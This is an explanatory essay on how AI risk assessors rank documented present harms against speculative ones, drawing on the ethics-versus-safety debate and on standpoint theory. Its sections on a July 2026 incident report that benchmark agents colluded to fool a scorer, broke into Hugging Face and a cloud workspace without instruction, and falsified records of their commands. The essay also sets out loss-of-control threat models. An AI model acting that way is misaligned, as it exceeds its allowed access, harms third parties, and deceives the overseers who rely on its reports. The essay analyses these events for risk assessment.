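# Prioritising Present and Speculative Future Harms in AI Risk Assessment

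## What is being ranked and why people disagree

AI risk assessment means listing the ways artificial intelligence could hurt people, judging how likely and how bad each one is, and deciding which to deal with first. The last step causes most of the difficulty. For example, a national regulator with money for only one new programme next year might have to choose between a present harm and a speculative one. It could audit an algorithm that scores benefit claimants for suspected fraud, where claimants have already shown that the system stopped their payments by mistake. Or it could prepare for a catastrophic AI failure of a kind nobody has ever seen, such as a system that its operators cannot shut down and that disables power and hospitals across the country. Two officials who agree on every fact about the benefits algorithm may still choose differently.

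### The vocabulary of a risk assessment

A harm is damage to people's health, income, liberty or rights, or to the institutions they depend on. A hazard is anything that can cause a harm. A risk is the possibility that a hazard leads to a harm, and assessors describe it by its severity and likelihood. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it occurred, including how badly it affects each person, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs within a stated period. The period matters because a constant one per cent chance each year comes to about 63 per cent over a century.

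| | Benefits-fraud algorithm | Catastrophic AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A scoring system that mistakes irregular income for fraud | A capable system that its operators cannot stop |
| Harm | Families lose rent money; some face prosecution | People die for want of power, water and medical care |
| Severity | Deep for each family, thousands of families, partly reversible | Deep, millions of people, mostly irreversible |
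| Likelihood within a year | Close to certain; auditors can count cases | Unknown; there are no cases to count |

The left-hand column describes a present harm, one that AI has already caused in documented cases. The right-hand column describes a speculative harm, which has no documented cases, so nobody can estimate its likelihood from past frequencies. Calling a harm speculative does not imply that it is unlikely.

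To calculate expected harm, the assessor multiplies the likelihood of each possible outcome by its severity and adds up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that the algorithm has a 90 per cent chance of wrongly cutting off 2,000 people next year and a 10 per cent chance of cutting off 10,000. Its expected harm is 0.9 × 2,000 + 0.1 × 10,000, or 2,800 people. Suppose also that the catastrophe would affect 5 million people. If its likelihood is one in a thousand, its expected harm is 5,000 people and preparing for it comes first. If its likelihood is one in ten thousand, the figure falls to 500 and the audit comes first. The regulator cannot determine from past cases which likelihood is right. The calculation so far also includes only the number of people affected, so a missed payment counts as much as a death.

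An assessment has five steps. The assessors first identify and list the hazards and the harms that could follow. They analyse each entry by estimating its likelihood and severity, then rank the entries. They treat the risks according to this ranking, by making a harm less likely (fixing the scoring rule), limiting the damage (a fast appeal, a backup power supply), or openly deciding to accept the risk. Finally, they review whether the treatment worked and whether the ranking should change in light of new evidence.

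A single programme has to rank harms, even if all of them matter, because it has one budget. Its inspectors will spend their hours on something whether or not anybody writes down why, and even an equal split between two harms is a ranking that gives both the same weight. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, said in 2023 that societies can manage several risks at once. This is true of societies because they have many budgets.

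When nobody sets priorities deliberately, attention tends to follow events. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter Normal Tech, give pandemics as the best-known case. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 influenza pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation. They think slow damage, such as chatbots taking traffic from news sites, is neglected for a different reason, which is that people get used to it. So a regulator who lets public pressure set the priorities shouldn't assume that it will favour either column of the table.

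### AI ethics and AI safety

Most of the entries on such lists come from two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Häggström, a mathematician who places his own work mostly on the safety side, describes the difference between them as one of emphasis. AI ethics deals with the effects of present-day systems: bias, deepfakes and misinformation, privacy, intellectual property, and energy use. AI safety deals mainly with what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, and so with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

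The labels "safety" and "ethics" mislead a little. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that a person singled out by a biased police system has a safety problem too, and that protecting people in the distant future is an ethical question. The older labels "near-term" and "long-term" are worse, because discrimination will be around for decades, while many safety researchers expect the dangerous systems within a few years. The paper also argues that the two camps are stereotypes, that many people belong to both or neither, and that members of both support many of the same policies.

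The communities differ in what they treat as evidence. Researchers in AI ethics work largely from harms that have happened to identifiable people. For example, The Boston Globe reported in 2023 that a facial recognition system had misidentified Randal Quran Reid of Atlanta. Police accused him of stealing purses in a state he had never visited, and he spent nearly a week in jail. An investigator can check a case like this, look for others and estimate how often the error occurs.

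AI safety researchers can't do that for a catastrophe that has not occurred, so they argue from premises. Häggström's basic case is that a machine far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world is possible, and that developers may build one fairly soon. Unless they make sure its goals fit human values, it may pursue other goals at our expense. He supports the first premise by noting that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search, which engineers should be able to improve on. He relies on theory for the premise about goals, arguing that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal and that nearly any goal gives a system reason to resist being turned off. He also cites small incidents in tests, such as GPT-4 deceiving people, as supporting evidence. Häggström grants that the premise about goals is "not literally proven" but thinks it would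 be foolish to ignore it.

Each side finds fault with the other's evidence. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, object that probabilities of catastrophe come from polling experts about something without precedent. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, their paper, contrasts such polls with frequencies observed over repeated trials. Safety researchers answer that a demand for past cases would rule out any warning about a first occurrence. Both points seem right to risk methodologists in this field and others, who distinguish expert opinion from observed frequency and don't equate a lack of past cases with a low probability.

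### The open letters of 2023

The differences became a public quarrel in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The letter warned of propaganda and the automation of jobs, as well as nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

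The first work in the letter's notes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Within days, its authors replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute founded by one of them, Timnit Gebru. They accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype" and of overlooking the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

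The reply overstated its differences with the letter. It said the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms listed in the reply, but the letter did raise machine-made propaganda and ask for liability when AI causes harm. The reply endorsed the letter's call for watermarks on synthetic media and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions. It went further in saying that migrants at automated borders, content moderators, artists and gig workers should have a say, and that academics with funding from Silicon Valley should not decide for them.

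On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. The signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, wrote that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Read strictly, the sentence does not rank extinction above wrongful arrests or any other present harm from AI, because it compares extinction only with dangers of a similar size. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also acknowledges immediate risks such as misinformation. Many critics still took the statement as a ranking, and one that suited AI companies because it made their products sound powerful. They also argued that attention to speculative catastrophes takes attention or resources from present harms, which is the distraction argument.

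Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, two of the center's philosophy fellows, shared part of the complaint. They wrote in The Boston Globe that talk of future risk should not divert attention from harms already under way, and criticised Hinton for saying that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. They argued that surveillance, discrimination and a possible catastrophe have a common cause, which is that companies gain by deploying systems that put the companies' interests ahead of everybody else's.

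### The dispute in autumn 2026

In 2026 the most prominent warnings came from inside the AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI firms signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the United States government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being told to. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within twenty-four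 hours.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed Amodei what a misaligned swarm does. He concedes that the attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 letter "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also rejects a halt now as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing and limits on speed.

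Some critics think the warnings are honest but mistaken. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher and company founder, said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that she worries about misinformation and agents with access to bank accounts, but not about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor call the warnings of extinction "sincere but simply wrong". Yet they accept that the world spends far too little guarding against catastrophes, and they consider Amodei's scenario of an internet takeover possible enough to deserve study.

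Others see self-interest. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru describes "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. She says company leaders advertise their systems as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves to escape liability under existing law. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) pointed to the money the companies stood to make from stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of extinction was again drawing attention away from existing risks, such as military systems that already help to kill people. President Trump dismissed the talk of danger to humanity as a "HOAX".

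Scott Alexander answered the charge in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried, and that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, and says more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is a good reply to the claim that the leaders invented the fear to sell products. It doesn't show that the fear is correct, and people who sincerely hold it can still use it to win favourable rules. Amodei's proposal for legislation weakens the claim that the companies only want to police themselves, but it doesn't settle how much they should shape the law.

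Evan Greer's position in Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) fits neither side. Greer distrusts the industry's leaders but agrees with them that the technology is dangerous, and calls for strict regulation to address the harm already done and prevent more.

### Likelihood, values and authority

Greer can hold that position because the dispute combines three questions that have to be answered separately: what is likely, what matters most, and who decides.

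Which harms are likely is a question of fact, however hard it is to answer. Bristow and colleagues suspect that disagreement over this question is a root of the whole dispute, because the safety community expects that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control, while the ethics community thinks the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Better evidence could in principle resolve this disagreement. The regulator's officials disagree in this way if one puts the chance of the catastrophe at one in a thousand, another puts it at one in ten thousand, and both would rank the programmes differently if their estimates changed.

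Even if the two officials agreed on the number, they might still disagree about which harm to prioritise. Bristow and his co-authors write that safety work leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics work gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Müller and Spielkamp hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. An official who agrees with them may choose the audit even after granting that the catastrophe has the larger expected harm. More data on AI systems won't change her mind, because she and her colleague disagree about how the data should be used to set priorities.

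Some of the disagreement is about who should decide. Hooker asks who gets to dictate a slowdown, and The Tribune's commentary *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* argues that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones to settle how much risk a society accepts. The linguist Emily Bender, who also co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, complains in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* about whose expertise counts in the news. Standpoint theorists, who study what people can learn by reflecting together on their social position, ask who draws up the list of harms in the first place.

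If a company gains from warning of a catastrophe, its self-interest is a reason to compare the warning with the views of people who gain nothing from it, and a strong reason not to let the company write the rules alone. But it is only weak evidence about whether the catastrophe will happen. The same reasoning applies to the benefits agency, which has an interest in reporting that the fraud algorithm works well. People claiming benefits may have no say in choosing the regulator's programme.

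## Deciding which harms are present and which are speculative

Other harms are harder to label than the regulator's two options. "AI cyberattack", for example, could mean breaking into a company's servers, which AI agents have done, or cutting off a country's electricity, which they have never done. Asking whether a harm belongs to the present or the future, as people often do in such cases, conflates several separate questions.

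### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different dimensions of a problem: whether today's systems or much more advanced ones cause it (capabilities), when its consequences reach society (impacts), how well researchers understand it (certainty), and how large its effects could be (extremity). All four are matters of degree.

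Writers often switch dimensions partway through a definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a policy guide that defines near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that will arise, or become much greater, only once AI is much more advanced. A problem that people already face and that better AI will make much worse fits both definitions.

The confusion also leads people to mistake what they disagree about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with a survey suggesting that experts didn't expect superhuman AI any time soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on when superhuman AI arrives. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and how feasible it is to work on the problem now.

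They did not rate the four harms below, but their dimensions are easy to apply to them as things stand in October 2026.

| Harm | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Today's systems, including simple ones | Immediate, though lost earnings can last a career | High | Serious for each applicant; many applicants |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Today's best systems | Immediate | High for break-ins, low for a national blackout | From a nuisance to mass deaths |
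| Gradual concentration of power | Today's systems and their successors | Over years or decades | Mixed: market shares are measurable, political effects much less so | Whole societies; hard to reverse |
| Loss of control over AI | Probably more advanced systems | Date unknown; possibly permanent | Low | Up to human extinction |

Only biased hiring and loss of control come close to the stereotypes of a near-term and a long-term problem, respectively. Concentration of power combines current technology with distant consequences, and Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect this combination. For instance, they ask whether injustices from today's algorithms could permanently worsen inequality.

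A harm counts as present if cases of it have been documented, and as speculative otherwise. This test uses only part of the certainty dimension and none of the other three dimensions. An algorithm wrongly stopping benefit payments next year therefore counts as a present harm, while loss of control would be speculative even if it were a month away.

### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

Some researchers think the harms in the upper rows of the table could eventually produce a catastrophe as bad as the one in the last row. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the accumulative hypothesis. Many smaller disruptions weaken societies' ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with what she regards as the conventional view, the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event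 that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her example of the decisive hypothesis is Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which eliminates people so that they can't switch it off.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Slightly condensed, it runs as follows:

1. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda make it nearly impossible for people to agree on facts. Mass surveillance discourages them from speaking freely and erodes their trust in institutions.
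2. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading systems make markets unstable. Criminals use insecure household devices to build networks for ever larger cyberattacks.
3. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
4. The blackouts crash the weakened markets, and riots follow. Distrust and disinformation get in the way of restoring order, while failures in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications.
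5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Some of these links have precedents. Kasirzadeh mentions trading errors that set off chains of automated responses, and power station failures that spread through an electrical grid. These cases are evidence that failures spread through connected systems, but not that the damage is permanent, since markets reopened and power was restored.

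The claim of irreversibility needs the most support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points out how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but it is poor evidence for a collapse without recovery, because most economies recovered and the connections that spread the virus also carried vaccines.

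Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently fragile world, but the trigger in her scenario, an attack on the power grids of three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy one. To find out how much the earlier harms contribute, researchers would have to compare recoveries, for example by checking whether regions where people trust official information less take longer to recover from similar blackouts. Kasirzadeh accepts that the hypothesis needs more work. Researchers still lack ways to set the critical thresholds, model the feedback between harms and calculate how smaller risks combine. She recommends computer simulations, which could test whether the steps fit together but would need real data on recovery to show that they are likely.

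She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. That seems fair, because neither kind of catastrophe has a documented case. An assessor should therefore list AI disinformation as a present harm and the collapse as a speculative one, and note the possible link between them. That link is a reason to take disinformation more seriously than its immediate damage would justify, though nobody can yet calculate how much more.

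The two hypotheses also call for different precautions. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international oversight of advanced AI to guard against a decisive catastrophe. To guard against accumulating harms, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

### One field and one list

If catastrophes can grow out of ordinary harms, it makes little sense for separate groups of experts to study the two. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, such as work on bias, privacy and misinformation, and not only research on catastrophes from future systems.

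Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that small and large harms often have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training text contained such material. They also point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Under the narrow definition, this research counts as safety work only if the researchers add that their results will carry over to future systems. The researchers most likely to add this already think catastrophes are what matters, so two teams could run similar experiments and only one would get credit for working on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that the narrow definition also keeps experts on present harms out of policy discussions and helps companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

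One worry is that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm, though they suspect it wouldn't. This is a good argument about who belongs in the field, but it doesn't settle which work should come first. They acknowledge that research on existing systems is easier to assess, so a funder who compares projects on merit could end up favouring work on present harms just because its results are easier to measure.

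In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) argue that ordinary risk management can handle both kinds of harm. They compare the problem to that of a chemicals company with high carbon emissions. Competent managers there would work to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a time when the whole business model may fail. The effort should be proportionate to each risk, and the responses should fit together. Sætra and Danaher warn against both missing a real existential risk and imagining one that doesn't exist.

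They sketch a matrix of likelihood against impact, tentatively placing bias as extremely likely with a lower impact and runaway AI as unlikely with a very high impact. However, they describe runaway AI as both "long-term" and "low probability" without giving separate reasons for each, even though a distant harm can be very likely and an imminent one improbable. Prunkl and Whittlestone complain about this kind of mixture.

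Sætra and Danaher also accept that some critics won't want to fill in a matrix at all, because they think that merely discussing extinction as a risk to be managed gives power to the people who warn of it. Sætra and Danaher suggest separating disagreements over how serious a particular risk is from disagreements over the political effects of talking about it.

### The agent attack of July 2026

Labels can go out of date quickly. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November 2025, El Louadi (2025) divided AI risks into observable and speculative ones. He listed job displacement, bias and concentrated power as observable. He listed superintelligence with goals that conflict with people's and AI that keeps improving itself as speculative, and marked both "None observed". He also counted strategic misalignment among the things that had not appeared in sixty years, and thought their absence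 should make people more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future. To his credit, he said that concrete, replicable evidence of the capabilities and failures involved would change the verdict.

Less than eight months later, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden string. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Most of the trouble came from agents stuck on the unsolved tasks.

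METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents turned a server for installing software into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had already obtained their flags by a shortcut. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had done it, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

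The agents took over a customer's workspace on Modal, a cloud computing company. They later ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

Several AI behaviours that were speculative in 2025 now have a documented case. AI agents have broken into other companies' systems without a person directing them to. Hundreds of agents with different tasks have cooperated to break their developer's rules, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their assignment. Agents have also falsified records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained a false record of a command or its output, although the examples METR found were small tests intended to fool the scorer,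 not people.

METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable, and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information from their report. But the central facts don't depend on METR, because OpenAI admits them despite some damage to its reputation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* also reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and attributed it to an autonomous agent five days before OpenAI came forward.

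So El Louadi's verdict no longer holds for strategic misalignment, at least in the modest sense of agents that plan for days towards a goal their developer doesn't want. It still holds for a misaligned superintelligence. The attack also gives no evidence on whether AI can keep improving itself.

A permanent loss of control remains speculative too. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July and later quarantined the main model. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, how the behaviour originated in training, or whether it belongs to a wider pattern. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives one investigator's personal view, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The evidence supports calling it a warning, but we can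 only guess whether it was the last one.

### Does the attack show independent intent?

Some commentators deny that the agents had any intent of their own. Fortune (2026) described them as simply completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while it worked out what it could do. OpenAI said its models had acted only to solve the evaluation problem.

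There are good reasons for this reading. The test called for hacking, OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards, and many agents faced tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded similar kinds of cheating. On this view, the agents used unforeseen means to pursue a goal that people had given them.

However, Fortune's article appeared four weeks before METR's report. The article's suggestion that the models may not have considered their work cheating fits badly with what METR read. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in reasoning that OpenAI published, then went on with it. Some agents abandoned their own tasks and took on goals from other agents. At least one agent refused to join in because it judged the activity malicious, as a reader pointed out on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,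 reasoning*.

The argument about loss of control does not require malice or goals that a machine invents for itself. In the paperclip example, people give a machine a harmless goal, and it hurts them as a means to that goal. Agents that break into a company to pass a test do something similar on a very small scale, so their lack of independent intent is no reason to dismiss the attack as evidence.

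Intent, or at least motive, matters for prevention. If impossible tasks and weak safeguards caused the attack, developers can change both, but if the agents have a general tendency to ignore limits when they get stuck, they will do the same in other settings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and to check whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

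### A procedure for sorting harms

An assessor can sort harms more reliably by writing down four things about each one: the documented cases, the causal steps that nobody has yet observed, the time horizon of the assessment, and the event that would change the label. Describing each harm narrowly and stating its scale also helps. "AI cyberattack" should be split into at least two entries. So should "concentration of power", because assessors can measure a few firms' control of computing power today but not their escape from democratic control. The time horizons below are examples.

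| Harm and label | Documented cases | Steps not yet observed | Time horizon | Event that would change the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into a company's systems without instruction (present) | Hugging Face, July 2026 | None | 1 year | Proof that a person directed the agents |
| Agents black out a country without instruction (speculative) | None | Agents reach the grid's controls and cut supply nationwide | 5 years | A national blackout that investigators trace to such agents |
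| People permanently lose control of AI (speculative) | None | Agents keep running despite efforts to stop them, and every later effort fails | 10 years | None that would come in time |
| Accumulated AI harms cause a permanent collapse (speculative) | None of a collapse; several of the contributing harms | The harms slow recovery from a shock, and recovery then fails for good | 20 years | None that would come in time |

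The last two rows need an extra precaution, because an assessor who waits for a documented case of a permanent catastrophe will be too late to prevent it. She should instead choose an earlier event to trigger a review, such as agents that keep running for a week while their developer tries to stop them. That would be a temporary loss of control and a reason to raise the estimated likelihood of a permanent one.

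Filling in the columns guards against two errors, the first of which is calling a harm speculative because it is unfamiliar. OpenAI came close to this in the weeks before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a security incident on 5 July did not know what these signs meant, and testing resumed after repairs that happened to wipe the board. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also reports that the company missed several signs of models breaking out of their test environments. The cases existed, but the people in charge had no category for them. An assessor should look for cases before asking whether a harm sounds plausible.

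The opposite error is to call a harm present because one step towards it has occurred. Agents have escaped from a test environment, but it doesn't follow that people have lost control of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has. The probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 32 at the start and 1 in 16 after the first step. The assessor should then double her estimate, but she still has no documented case of the catastrophe.

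People who doubt the catastrophe can make this mistake as well. El Louadi lists job displacement as a documented risk and puts its current impact at more than 300 million jobs "at risk". But a job at risk is one that somebody may lose later. Any jobs already lost to AI count as documented cases, and the rest of the 300 million are a forecast.

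## How social position shapes which harms are noticed

An assessor who sorts harms by documented cases relies on people noticing and reporting those cases. In the benefits example, claimants reported that the fraud algorithm had stopped their payments by mistake. If each had assumed that she had filled in a form wrongly, the regulator would have had no cases to count, and a careful assessor would have called the harm speculative. Which harms count as documented therefore depends partly on what people's social position lets them notice, and on whether anyone believes their reports.

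Standpoint theory is the best-known account of how social position shapes which harms people notice. Feminist philosophers and social scientists developed it from the late 1970s, mainly to explain what the sciences had missed about women's lives.

### The claims of standpoint theory

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, identify three claims that standpoint theorists share:

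1. **Situated knowledge.** What people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation.
2. **Achievement.** A standpoint is a critical understanding that a group reaches by reflecting together on oppressive arrangements and resisting them. Nobody inherits it.
3. **Epistemic advantage.** On some questions, people who have reached the standpoint of a marginalised group know more than people who haven't.

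Donna Haraway, a historian of science, gave the best-known account of situated knowledge in *Situated Knowledges* (1988), where she attacked the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere in particular. She did not conclude that all views are equally good, and she warned against romanticising the views of people with little power. Fazelpour and Fleisher explain situated knowledge as the claim that a person's situation affects her concepts and habits of attention as well as her evidence. For example, someone who has dealt with benefits offices for years may recognise from the wording of a letter that no human has looked at her file.

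The achievement claim goes back to the political theorist Nancy Hartsock, whose *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983) adapted Marx's argument that workers can understand capitalism in a way its owners can't. Women do most of the unpaid work of running homes and raising children, and Hartsock argued that an analysis starting from this work reveals what the usual picture of society leaves out. This understanding takes analysis and political struggle, so being a woman is not enough to have it. For example, a claimant whose payment stops may blame herself, but if twenty claimants compare their letters, they may notice that they all have irregular income and work out what the algorithm is doing. A lawyer who has never claimed benefits can reach the same understanding by going through the cases with them, while a claimant who never talks to the others may not.

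The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described a classic case of epistemic advantage in *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986). Black women who worked as servants in white households saw the families at close range without belonging to them, and noticed things about power that the families took for granted. Drawing on such cases, the philosopher Sandra Harding argued that research should start from the lives of marginalised people and examine the researchers' own assumptions as critically as anything else. She called the result "strong objectivity". Harding did not claim that marginalised people are always right. Alison Wylie also rejected automatic privilege in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), arguing that researchers have to find out case by case whether a position brings an advantage, and on which questions.

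### Harms that go unheard or unnamed

People who recognise a harm may still fail to get it included in a risk assessment. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes one reason, testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. For example, a caseworker who assumes that claimants lie might treat a complaint about an algorithm as a sign of fraud and never pass it on to the regulator.

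In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s to escape a professor who kept groping her. Wood applied for unemployment insurance but had no accepted way to describe why she had left. She gave personal reasons, and the office rejected her claim. The women who took up her case settled on the term "sexual harassment" for what had happened to her.

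A similar case in AI began when Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that face-tracking software did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She called the problem the "coded gaze", meaning that software reflects the priorities and blind spots of the people who build it. She and Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial systems that classify people's gender from photographs. Their *Gender Shades* (2018) reported error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

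The conceptual gap was smaller than in Wood's case, because researchers had written about biased computer systems since the 1990s. Naming the problem did not show how common it was. Buolamwini and Gebru had to measure that, and they could because they had technical training as well as a reason to look. Buolamwini's position was close to that of Collins's "outsider within".

An assessor who takes her list of harms from existing safety tests will inherit gaps of this kind. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 such tests and found that 170 (81 per cent) check only for known types of harm, using prepared triggers. Only five covered problems that researchers elsewhere had documented but safety testers rarely consider, a category in which Yu and colleagues include harms that fall mainly on vulnerable groups. Only two checked for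 entirely unforeseen behaviour. Both research communities therefore have reason to criticise the usual list.

### What four people are placed to see

The assessor can look for gaps in her list by asking what people in different positions would add to it. The four below are illustrations. A data labeller is paid to sort or rate the examples that developers use to train and test AI.

| Position | Placed to see | Hard to see from there |
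|---|---|---|
| Benefits claimant | Payments that stop without a reason; appeals that take longer than a landlord will wait | How often the algorithm errs across all claimants |
| Data labeller | Disturbing material; vague instructions; minority judgements that the employer throws away | What the finished system does to its users |
| Security engineer | Break-ins, stolen passwords and weaknesses that an AI agent could exploit | Harms that leave no trace in a log, such as an unfair refusal |
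| Laboratory researcher | How models behave before release, including what agents write in their reasoning | What happens to people once a government office buys the system |

The table covers only situated knowledge. To develop a standpoint from it, people have to compare what they see, which is much easier for some than for others. Researchers in a laboratory can talk to one another every day, while data labellers often work alone through online platforms and may not know who else has the same job.

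Any advantage is also limited to particular questions. The claimant is a better source than the laboratory researcher on whether appeals work, but a worse one on whether agents can escape from a test environment. If all the list's contributors come from the bottom two rows, it will probably cover cyberattacks well and wrongful decisions poorly. The reverse is true of a list drawn up by welfare lawyers.

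### Harms nobody has experienced

Standpoint theory fits speculative harms less well. Fazelpour and Fleisher say that a standpoint requires direct or shared experience of resisting a particular kind of oppression. Nobody has lived through a permanent loss of control over AI, so no group has a standpoint on it.

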